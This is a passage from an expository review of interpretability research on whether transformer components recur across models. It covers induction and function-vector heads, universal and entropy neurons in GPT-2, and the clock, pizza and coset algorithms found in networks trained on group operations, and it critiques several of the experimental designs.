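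The result reversed when they measured in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues had, by comparing the loss at tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" to refer to two abilities. Induction heads help a model use repetition in a long text but contribute much less to learning a task from examples.

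The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures their effect on few-shot tasks, so removing them should harm few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, which prevents the most direct circularity, but the tasks were similar in kind. The result is stronger evidence that the induction score is a poor guide to few-shot learning than that function-vector heads fully explain it.

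Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from many stages. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, which then declined, but no head shifted from high function-vector scores to high induction scores.

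Induction may be a simple early method that some heads later replace with a better one. Alternatively, these heads may be polysemantic, and their induction scores may fall as they learn additional functions. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which is hard to explain if induction always comes first. Function-vector heads without much induction behaviour were also important, which is unexpected if a head's importance depends on combining the two behaviours.

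*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that reused some of its layers. In all three, ablating function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did. The damage from ablating induction heads grew further into the text, and in the two modified models it eventually exceeded the damage from ablating function-vector heads.

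*Reading Without a Reader* shows that a head can score high and still have little effect, even on copying. The top-scoring head was far above chance in all eight models tested. Removing it made a significant difference in one OPT model and two Pythia models, but little or none in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may have done the copying when the top one was missing. Removing the MLP from the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head.

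A component can recur in nearly every model while its importance varies. Yin and Steinhardt therefore consider their results a challenge to strong versions of the universality hypothesis.

### Other heads found by score

Researchers have defined several other kinds of head in the same way. Successor heads promote the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Retrieval heads copy a requested fact out of a long text.

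Previous-token heads, which supply the records that induction heads use, are the simplest kind. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used them to examine what it means for two models to have the same component. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence. Components in different models can

- do the same job
- form at the same stage of training
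- occupy similar layers
- connect to other components in similar ways
- correspond to similar regions of the space of weights.

Trott measured when and where previous-token heads form in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs with different random seeds for each size. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the preceding token in ten English stories. Strong previous-token attention emerged after about 2 billion training tokens at every size. Its growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The layer where these heads formed was much less consistent, even between runs that differed only in their seed.

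Larger models developed the pattern earlier and reached higher peaks. The measurement may explain part of this difference, because it took the highest-scoring head in each model, and a model with more heads has more chances of a high maximum. Trott also notes that the study measured attention and did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. It therefore shows that the pattern recurs at a similar time, but not whether the heads have the same function.

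### What the score led researchers to study

The prefix-matching score gave researchers a quick way to choose which heads to study. Crosbie and Shutova, *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* all ranked heads by this score, ablated those at the top and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. This design can show that high-scoring heads matter more than average ones, but not that they matter more than the best heads of some other kind, because a random sample will contain few of those.

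The streetlight effect was fairly strong here. For several years, many researchers regarded induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning, although the same models contained other heads that mattered more for few-shot tasks. This happened because researchers had no rival score to compare with the induction score for a long time, not because of a problem with the induction score itself. Once they had a rival, the induction score made the claim easy to test.

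Some heads still have no score. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a six-layer attention-only model that forms in the second half of training. It is not an induction head, yet removing it has an effect similar to undoing the phase change. They left open what it is. A head with such a large effect would be an obvious candidate for a study of universality, but researchers have no name or score with which to look for it in other models.

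Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, started from the weights and chose no behaviour in advance. For each pair of components, Wang calculated how closely the directions that the earlier one writes to match those that the later one reads from:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the earlier component's writing matrix, R is the later one's reading matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later component cannot read anything the earlier one writes. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in which the components communicate. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the average would be about 0.0013.

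The known induction circuits were among the strongest connections between heads. Wang also grouped the heads by their connections, and one group contained all five known induction heads. Removing that group reduced the model's ability to copy from context by 94.7 percent. This method found the induction heads without using the test for them, so they are not prominent only because people had that test.

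The same map shows that the familiar names cover little of the model. Between 70 and 89 percent of head pairs were aligned much more or much less than expected by chance. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, so even the lower figure would mean more than 6,600 unusual pairs. The best-known circuit traced by hand in this model, which identifies who receives something in a sentence, has about two dozen heads. Some of the other pairs may do nothing important, because the map shows which components could communicate, not which ones do on real text.

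## Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

Researchers can also look for recurring neurons without first describing any of them. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared every MLP neuron in one GPT-2 model with every MLP neuron in four others. They selected the neurons with close counterparts and only then tried to work out what those neurons do.

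The method comes from research on image classifiers. In 2015 Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture from different random starting weights and matched neurons whose activations rose and fell together over many images. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the networks had learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. Dalvi and colleagues applied the idea to language in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). They trained several models on the same task and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They expected the top neurons to be important to the task, whatever linguistic property each one encoded. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues used matching to find what they called Rosetta neurons, which are shared across a varied collection of vision models.

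### Excess correlation

The main experiment used five versions of GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons each, or 98,304 in all. They had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, and therefore different starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues chose these conditions to favour universality. If few neurons recur between such similar models, even fewer should recur between models that differ more.

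They ran the models on 100 million tokens of varied text. For neuron i in the first model and neuron j in another, they calculated the correlation

ρᵢⱼ = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

where v is a neuron's activation on a token, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the team kept running totals from which it could calculate every correlation at the end.

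The best of 98,304 candidates will often look like a fairly good match even if a neuron has no real counterpart. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of them, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer's activation space, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. The mixtures contain much the same information as the neurons, so a neuron that matches both equally well is no evidence that the two models share individual neurons.

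The excess correlation is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the other models:

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ [maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ]

M is the set of four other models, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a random mixture. For example, if a neuron's best matches in the four models have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, their average is 0.85. If its best matches among the mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6.

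### How many neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no principle determines the threshold. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium met this threshold, or 1.27 percent (the paper gives 1.23). The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT2-small. The team suggested that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size cannot fully explain the differences because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small.

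A neuron that matched well in one model usually matched well in the others. For universal neurons, the best correlation in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

These percentages measure the share of neurons that are universal, which can differ greatly from the share of features that are. Suppose a neuron in one model responds equally to features A and B. In a second model, one neuron responds equally to A and C, and another to B and D. If the features vary independently and by the same amount, the first neuron's correlation with each of the other two is 0.5. Subtracting the baseline leaves less than 0.5, so the neuron fails the test even though both models have features A and B. If many neurons are polysemantic, two networks could share most of their features and still have few universal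 neurons.

Duplicates have the opposite effect, since the 1,253 universal neurons may represent far fewer features. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates within a single model, including 105 neurons for the marker at the beginning of a text. They suggested that some duplicates respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. The same could be true of neurons matched between models. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.8 share only 64 percent of their variance, so they could still differ in the way that made Olah and colleagues distrust correlations.

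The preprint cited the low count as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour. The published version omits this conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues have since found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Neurons can therefore be a useful unit for studying one model even if they seldom match neurons in another.

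### Naming the matched neurons

Gurnee and colleagues first compared the statistics of universal neurons with those of other neurons. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected if each one detects a specific thing. The values of the other neurons, measured before the non-linear step, roughly followed a bell curve.

The team then inspected many universal neurons by hand and wrote several hundred automated tests to classify them. Each test gave every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contained a digit or was all in capitals. Some labels came from spaCy, a program that identifies parts of speech and other grammatical properties. The score for a test was the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that the label removed:

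1 − [(1 − β)·σ²(v | y = 0) + β·σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here y is the label, β is the share of tokens with the label 1, and σ² is the variance of the activation v, either overall or within one group of tokens. Suppose 10 percent of tokens contain a digit, and a neuron's activation averages 5 on those tokens and 0 on the others, with a variance of 0.5 in each group. The overall variance is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 2.75. The score is 1 − 0.5/2.75, or about 0.82, so the label explains most of the variance in the neuron's activation.

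Gurnee and colleagues described six common families:

- Unigram neurons respond to one word or part of a word. They were the most common family, and most were in the first two layers.
- Alphabet neurons respond most to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons of this kind existed for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to what the preceding token was, and were most common in layers 4 to 6.
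- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical writing, text that is not in English, or places in Japan.

The researchers' expectations mattered at this stage. After noticing one neuron that seemed to respond whenever the preceding token contained a comma, they reran the unigram tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more neurons that respond to the previous token. They borrowed their test for position neurons from *Neurons in Large Language Models*, in which Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied the OPT family of models and also found many neurons in the early layers that detect particular tokens. The grammatical tests could identify only categories that linguists had already defined.

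Semantic neurons were the hardest to test for, because no program can label every topic or concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested for them using the source of each text and topics they had labelled by hand, and wrote that this left many interpretable neurons undiscovered and uncategorised. The relative sizes of the families therefore depend partly on which tests were easy to write. Unigram neurons, for example, may be the largest family partly because a test for every token can be made directly from the vocabulary.

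None of this affected the count of universal neurons, because a neuron qualified through its correlations, whether or not any test could explain it. In the searches for curve detectors and induction heads, by contrast, a component had to fit a description before researchers could count it.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote that the universal neurons usually have clear interpretations, which suggests that most could be named. But this is a general judgement, and neither the preprint nor the published version reports what share of the neurons any test explained.

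Even with that share, we would need to know how many of all neurons are nameable to tell whether nameable neurons recur more often than others. Suppose 90 percent of the universal neurons are nameable. If only 10 percent of all neurons are nameable, then about 11 percent of nameable neurons recur, compared with 0.14 percent of the rest. If 90 percent of all neurons are nameable, both groups recur at the same rate of 1.27 percent. The first case looks closer to the truth, because the values of non-universal neurons do not suggest that each detects one specific thing. In both cases, though, most nameable neurons have no counterpart by this measure.

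The measure may also favour neurons that are easy to name. A neuron that detects only the word "on" can be matched in any model with a neuron for that word, but a polysemantic neuron can be matched only if another model happens to combine the same unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues considered this extremely unlikely, so they had predicted that universal neurons would tend to respond to one thing each. Easily named neurons would then be common among the matches even if the features in polysemantic neurons recurred just as often.

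### Patterns in the output weights

Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effects on the model's output. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activations into a score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Some neurons raised or lowered the logits of a small group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and left most others almost unchanged. For these neurons, the product has a few extreme values among many small ones, so a simple statistic can detect them without anyone specifying the tokens.

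Neurons that promote a group of tokens became increasingly common from about halfway through the model, and neurons that suppress a group became much more common at the very end. This pattern was very similar in all five GPT2-medium models and largely the same in five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Models can therefore organise their neurons in similar ways even when few individual neurons have counterparts in other models. Other neurons act on the model's internal components, for example by making an attention head attend to the first token, which switches the head off.

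### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found what they called entropy neurons while examining neurons with large weights. Training had penalised large weights, so they expected these neurons to be important. Most of the ones they checked responded only to the beginning of a text. But the neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights, in the final layer of GPT2-medium, had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. It changed them only slightly, and a final-layer neuron can affect nothing else, so it seemed to have no use that would justify its large weights.

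Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, which rescales the model's activations to a standard size before the unembedding matrix converts them into logits. An entropy neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, and the normalisation then shrinks the rest of the activations.

For example, suppose the part of the activations that affects the logits has a length of 3, and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, so after rescaling, the part that affects the logits is only 3/5 as large as it would have been without the neuron. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens become 2.4, 1.2 and 0, and the probabilities change from about 87, 12 and 2 percent to 72, 22 and 7 percent. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. These neurons are called entropy neurons because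 entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly large values. The normalisation factor rose sharply and the predictions became less certain, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes predictions more certain. But higher activation of the entropy neuron sometimes reduced entropy, so they thought the full mechanism might be more complicated.

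Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism more directly in GPT-2 Small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first letting the normalisation adjust and then holding its scale fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect. They also found that about a dozen of the model's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the unembedding matrix's output, and that entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions.

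When a model continues a repeated sequence with its induction heads, for instance, the entropy neurons lower its confidence, which reduces the loss if the prediction is wrong. This function would be hard to guess from the texts that activate an entropy neuron alone. The usual measure of a neuron's effect on the logits would also miss it, because that measure ignores changes in the normalisation. Katz and Belinkov had noticed the same neurons earlier and suspected that they added a constant bias.

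Once researchers understood entropy neurons, they could search for them in other models. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that act through normalisation and write mainly to directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. They found them in Llama 2 7B and obtained broadly consistent results in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. Researchers first discovered entropy neurons by investigating unexplained weights, much as they discovered high-low frequency detectors by investigating unexplained neurons, but the evidence that entropy neurons recur across model families comes from a targeted search.

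Weights alone are not enough to identify the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examines versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation. The same neurons still had large weights and little direct effect on the logits, but they could no longer work through normalisation. A search for the unusual weights would still count them as entropy neurons.

### Universal neurons during training

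In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used excess correlation to study when universal neurons form and whether they last. They examined five GPT-2 Small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training), comparing the first model with each of the other four on 5 million tokens. The table gives the average percentage of neurons that passed each of three thresholds.

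| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The choice of threshold affects the share of universal neurons much more than these 200,000 steps of training do. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the share, and raising it to 0.6 cuts the share by more than half. Universal neurons are a minority at every threshold, but the figure of "about 5 percent" depends as much on the threshold as on the models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16 percent for GPT2-small, because Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four models before applying the threshold.

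Nandan and colleagues concluded that universal neurons emerge early and increase steadily. But at the first measurement, the share of universal neurons at the 0.5 threshold was already 83 percent of the share at the last measurement. Most of the emergence therefore happened before they started measuring, so their data cannot show whether it was gradual or sudden.

They also measured persistence, the probability that a neuron that is universal at one stage is still universal at a later one. Persistence was above 80 percent overall and above 90 percent in the last two layers, but lower in the middle layers. It would be only about 5 percent if universal status were reassigned at random at each stage, so chance does not explain the stability. However, the study does not report how much non-universal neurons changed, so neurons in general may change little between these stages.

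### Does ablation show that universal neurons matter?

Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter to the model by setting the neurons' outputs to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed. They reported that the predictions changed substantially when they removed all the universal neurons, but only minimally when they removed all the non-universal ones. They concluded that universal neurons are "core components of the model's learned algorithm."

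The second result is hard to believe as described. About 94 percent of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons were non-universal at the last stage. If removing all of these roughly 34,800 neurons hardly affected the predictions, almost all of the model's MLP neurons would be unnecessary. That would be especially surprising because non-universal neurons are active more often than universal ones, so setting them to zero should disturb the model on more tokens. The control may have removed fewer neurons than the description implies, or the ablation may not have worked as intended.

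If the control was actually a small sample of non-universal neurons, the result is more plausible, but the comparison is still unfair. Universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing one can remove a larger contribution whether or not other models share it. Many also have near-duplicates that are universal, so removing all universal neurons removes the duplicates too. Removing a sample of other neurons might leave similar ones in place that perform the same function.

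Nandan and colleagues also found that removing universal neurons from the first layer did far more damage than removing them from any later layer. Gurnee and colleagues had found many unigram neurons in the first two layers and thought that they supplement the model's initial representation of each token. Damage in these layers affects everything that follows. The layer-by-layer comparisons in the 2025 study partly account for this difference between layers, but they compare all the universal neurons in a layer with all the other neurons in it.

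A better control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons from the same layers, matched for weight size and how often they activate. It would also replace each activation with its average rather than zero, as Stolfo and colleagues did, because zero may be unusual for some neurons. Without such a control, the experiment is reasonable evidence that the universal neurons together contribute to the model's predictions, but poor evidence that the other neurons contribute little. Gurnee and colleagues were more cautious about their own study, writing that its focus on a subset of individual neurons ignored the vast majority of the network's computation.

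## Networks trained on modular addition and other group operations

Researchers can try to explain all of a small network trained on a mathematical task, because they know every possible input and its correct answer. But groups that examined the same kinds of network have disagreed about which algorithm the networks learned, and therefore about whether different networks converge on the same one.

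### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible questions, and the networks saw 30 percent of them in training. They soon memorised those answers, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data they began to answer the other questions correctly.

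From the weights of one network, Nanda and colleagues read a method based on trigonometry. With a modulus of 12, it would work as follows:

1. The network places each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.
2. It combines them using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.
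3. It gives each possible answer the score cos(x + y − z), where z is the answer's own angle. The score is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

A lead of 0.13 is small, so the network repeats the calculation with other spacings, called frequencies. If neighbouring numbers are 150 degrees apart, 2 again scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the network adds the two sets of scores, the correct answer totals 2 and no other answer totals more than 1.

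The main network used five frequencies. A sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95 percent of the variance in its output scores. Removing those frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These results are strong evidence for the circles and the scores. Barez and colleagues still describe the algorithm these networks learn as trigonometric identities. Later disputes have mostly been about step 2, how the network combines the two numbers.

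### Groups and their representations

The integers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with any other, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and when several elements are combined in a row, it doesn't matter which neighbours are combined first. The ways of shuffling a row of cards also form a group, because one shuffle followed by another amounts to a single shuffle. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, which make up the group S₅.

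Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one algorithm for all finite groups, with the trigonometric method as a special case. The project began with a conversation about a connection with representation theory, so the researchers expected a particular answer early on. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Every finite group has a limited number of basic representations, which combine to form all the others. For modular addition, these basic representations correspond to the frequencies in the trigonometric method.

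Three cards are enough to show how the algorithm works. The six ways to shuffle them match the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle whose corners stand for the three positions in the row. Each shuffle therefore has a 2 × 2 matrix that rotates or reflects the triangle.

1. The network looks up the matrices for the two shuffles, b (done first) and a (done second).
2. It multiplies them to get the matrix for the combined shuffle, ab.
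3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies this by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is called the trace.

If c is correct, undoing it leaves the triangle unchanged, and the trace is 2. The trace is 0 if c differs from the correct answer by a swap of two cards, and −1 if it differs by a rotation of all three.

In a network trained on S₅, the traces of two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the output scores. Chughtai and colleagues then examined four networks for each combination of seven groups and two architectures. In every combination, the representations the networks used explained, on average, more than 93 percent of the variance in their embedding and output weights.

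Networks varied in which representations they learned, how many they learned and in what order, even when they differed only in their random seed. Among 50 networks trained on S₅, most used two representations, but some used more, and transformers consistently used fewer than simpler networks. Chughtai and colleagues called this "mixed evidence" for universality because it supported the weak form and counted against the strong one.

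### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S₅ and S₆ and described a different algorithm. It relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. Among the six shuffles of three cards, for example, the two that leave the first card in place form a subgroup. Its cosets divide the six shuffles into three pairs, according to where each shuffle sends the first card.

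In this account, a neuron helps determine a simple fact, such as whether the card that starts in place 1 ends in place 3 after shuffle b and then shuffle a. Suppose places 1, 2 and 3 are assigned the values 2, 0 and −2. Shuffle a contributes the value of the place whose card it moves to place 3. Shuffle b contributes minus the value of the place to which it moves the card from place 1. If these are the same place, the card ends in place 3 and the two contributions sum to zero.

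Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. The neuron is active only when the sum is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed is active when it is negative. When either neuron is active, the network lowers the scores of the two shuffles that would have put the card in place 3. Three cards give nine such questions, which together rule out every answer except the correct one.

Stander and colleagues noticed this pattern while looking at the values going into individual neurons. To test it, they measured how much a neuron's input f varies within the cosets of a subgroup H:

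C = Σ Var(f within each coset of H) / Var(f)

C is zero if the input depends only on the coset. They calculated C for all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 subgroups of S₆, and took the lowest value for each neuron. This value was below 1 for more than 99.2 percent of neurons in 228 networks, and below 0.000001 for the vast majority. They did not assume in advance which subgroup a neuron would use, but their method could detect only coset patterns.

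### Why the same measurements fit both accounts

The three cards also show why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. The correct answer puts all 3 cards in the right place, an answer that differs from it by a swap puts 1 card there, and an answer that differs by a rotation puts 0. The corresponding traces are 2, 0 and −1, always one less than the number of cards in the right place. A network that counts matching cards would therefore rank the answers exactly as a network that multiplies matrices would. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this, so the correlation between output scores and traces does not favour either account.

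Chughtai and colleagues had also recovered the matrix for the combined shuffle from the hidden layer, but this does not show that the network multiplies matrices. The output scores are a linear function of the hidden layer, so if the scores follow the traces, the entries of that matrix must be recoverable from the hidden layer whatever method the network used. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a representation that records only whether a shuffle is odd or even and whose matrices are single numbers.

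They also tested their own prediction that the network would do better if its neurons took the absolute value of negative sums instead of setting them to zero, which loses information. With this change and no retraining, accuracy remained at 100 percent and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The representation account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

This evidence was weaker than it looked. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction.

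### Verified bounds on accuracy

Wu and colleagues proposed an account that combines the other two. In the triangle example, each matrix moves corners onto corners. A neuron can respond to one corner's position along a fixed line after the move. Its input then comes from a representation, because a matrix moves the corner, and is constant on cosets, because the corner can land in only three places. The numbers 2, 0 and −2 in the card example are proportional to the horizontal positions of the corners of a triangle with a level base.

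This account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Two representations of S₅ both use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn one much more often than the other. The matrices of the one learned more often can permute a set of just 5 points, which takes 5² = 25 neurons, whereas the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

To measure how complete each account was, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They built an idealised network that followed the account exactly and calculated how far the correct answer's score exceeded the others. They then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 and these differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right, but if they could reduce it by 7, the proof doesn't establish whether the network answers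 that question correctly.

They applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅, all of which were in fact almost perfectly accurate.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every question | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was close to 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. Many of the failures had identifiable causes. For example, some networks had neurons that measured the points along different lines, and some had no neuron for certain combinations of points. The representation account alone gave no useful guarantee, because it did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

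Although a guarantee near 100 percent strongly supports an account, a guarantee of zero is not strong evidence against it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned the coset account into a proof. Their result matters for universality because researchers who looked only for the representation pattern, or only for the coset pattern, would have found it in all 100 networks, although the fullest available account of the mechanism covered only about half of them.

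Representations help to predict what a network can learn. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) restricted networks to chosen representations of twelve groups. For two of the groups, ordinary networks had not generalised after 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, but restricted networks did so after 700 and 304, respectively. When the chosen representations could not distinguish some elements, performance levelled off at between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted level. These experiments show that the right representations are enough for the task, but not how a network combines two elements, because the coset method can use the same representations.

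### Clock and pizza

The work on S₅ shows that one set of measurements can fit several mechanisms. Research on modular addition raised the opposite possibility, that researchers had treated similar networks as different.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and concluded in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the networks learn at least two algorithms. They called the trigonometric method the "clock". It requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. They found another method, which they called the "pizza", in a transformer whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant.

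The pizza method averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the dial, such as 1 + 1, 7 + 7 or 8 + 6, has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. The network can therefore identify the sum from the line the midpoint is on, using absolute values instead of multiplication. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre of the dial, whatever their sum.

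For one frequency w, the scores for an answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula depends on the distance between the inputs. On the dial, it is 0.87 for the inputs 8 and 6, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 7. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula.

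Zhong and colleagues then built networks with attention ranging from constant to fully trainable. They classified the networks by how much the correct answer's score depended on a − b and by whether the two inputs affected the output symmetrically. The algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and some networks seemed to use both. This looked like a counterexample to universality, since networks trained on the same data had apparently learned different algorithms.

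Zhong and colleagues' comparison included only networks whose embeddings formed clear circles. These made up 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. They left the others for future study, including some whose embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. Some of these may have been less unusual than they looked, because the test for circles used principal components, which can mix two frequencies of similar strength into one irregular curve.

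### One geometry for both

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the clock and pizza networks learned the same algorithm. They compared Zhong's two architectures with two simpler networks, one that adds the embeddings of the two numbers and one that places them side by side. They grouped the neurons in each layer by main frequency instead of interpreting them one at a time. For each group, they treated each of the 59² = 3,481 input pairs as a point whose coordinates were the inputs the group's neurons received for that pair, and studied the shape the points formed.

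Their theory starts from earlier evidence that most first-layer neurons receive a sum of two waves:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the points form a flat disc, as in the pizza method. If they are independent, the points form a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. With a pure clock method, the points would form a circle, which this type of neuron cannot produce.

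In each of two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one clock and one pizza, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the group of neurons examined, and the points formed a disc. In the network that placed the embeddings side by side, the points formed a torus.

They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If φ and ψ are equal, the two inputs in that pair should be the same or close together, and in both of Zhong's architectures they usually were. On a statistical measure that is zero for identical distributions, the two architectures differed from each other by about 0.02 to 0.03 and from the side-by-side network by 0.17 to 0.21. The researchers also counted the holes in the shapes, which distinguishes a disc from a circle or a torus, and found the two architectures nearly identical in networks with one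 to three layers.

This is good evidence that the "clock" networks are not pure clocks, at least in their first layer. But the clock and pizza architectures still differed by 0.78 on Zhong's measure of symmetry, although individual networks overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain that trainable attention performs a weak form of multiplication, so some neurons also contain a term that depends on the sum a + b. The clock and the pizza therefore look more like two ends of a range than separate algorithms.

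The wider claim that all four architectures share one geometry depends on a generous definition of "one geometry". The torus and the disc are different shapes, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count them as one family because flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc.

### How a template changes the verdict

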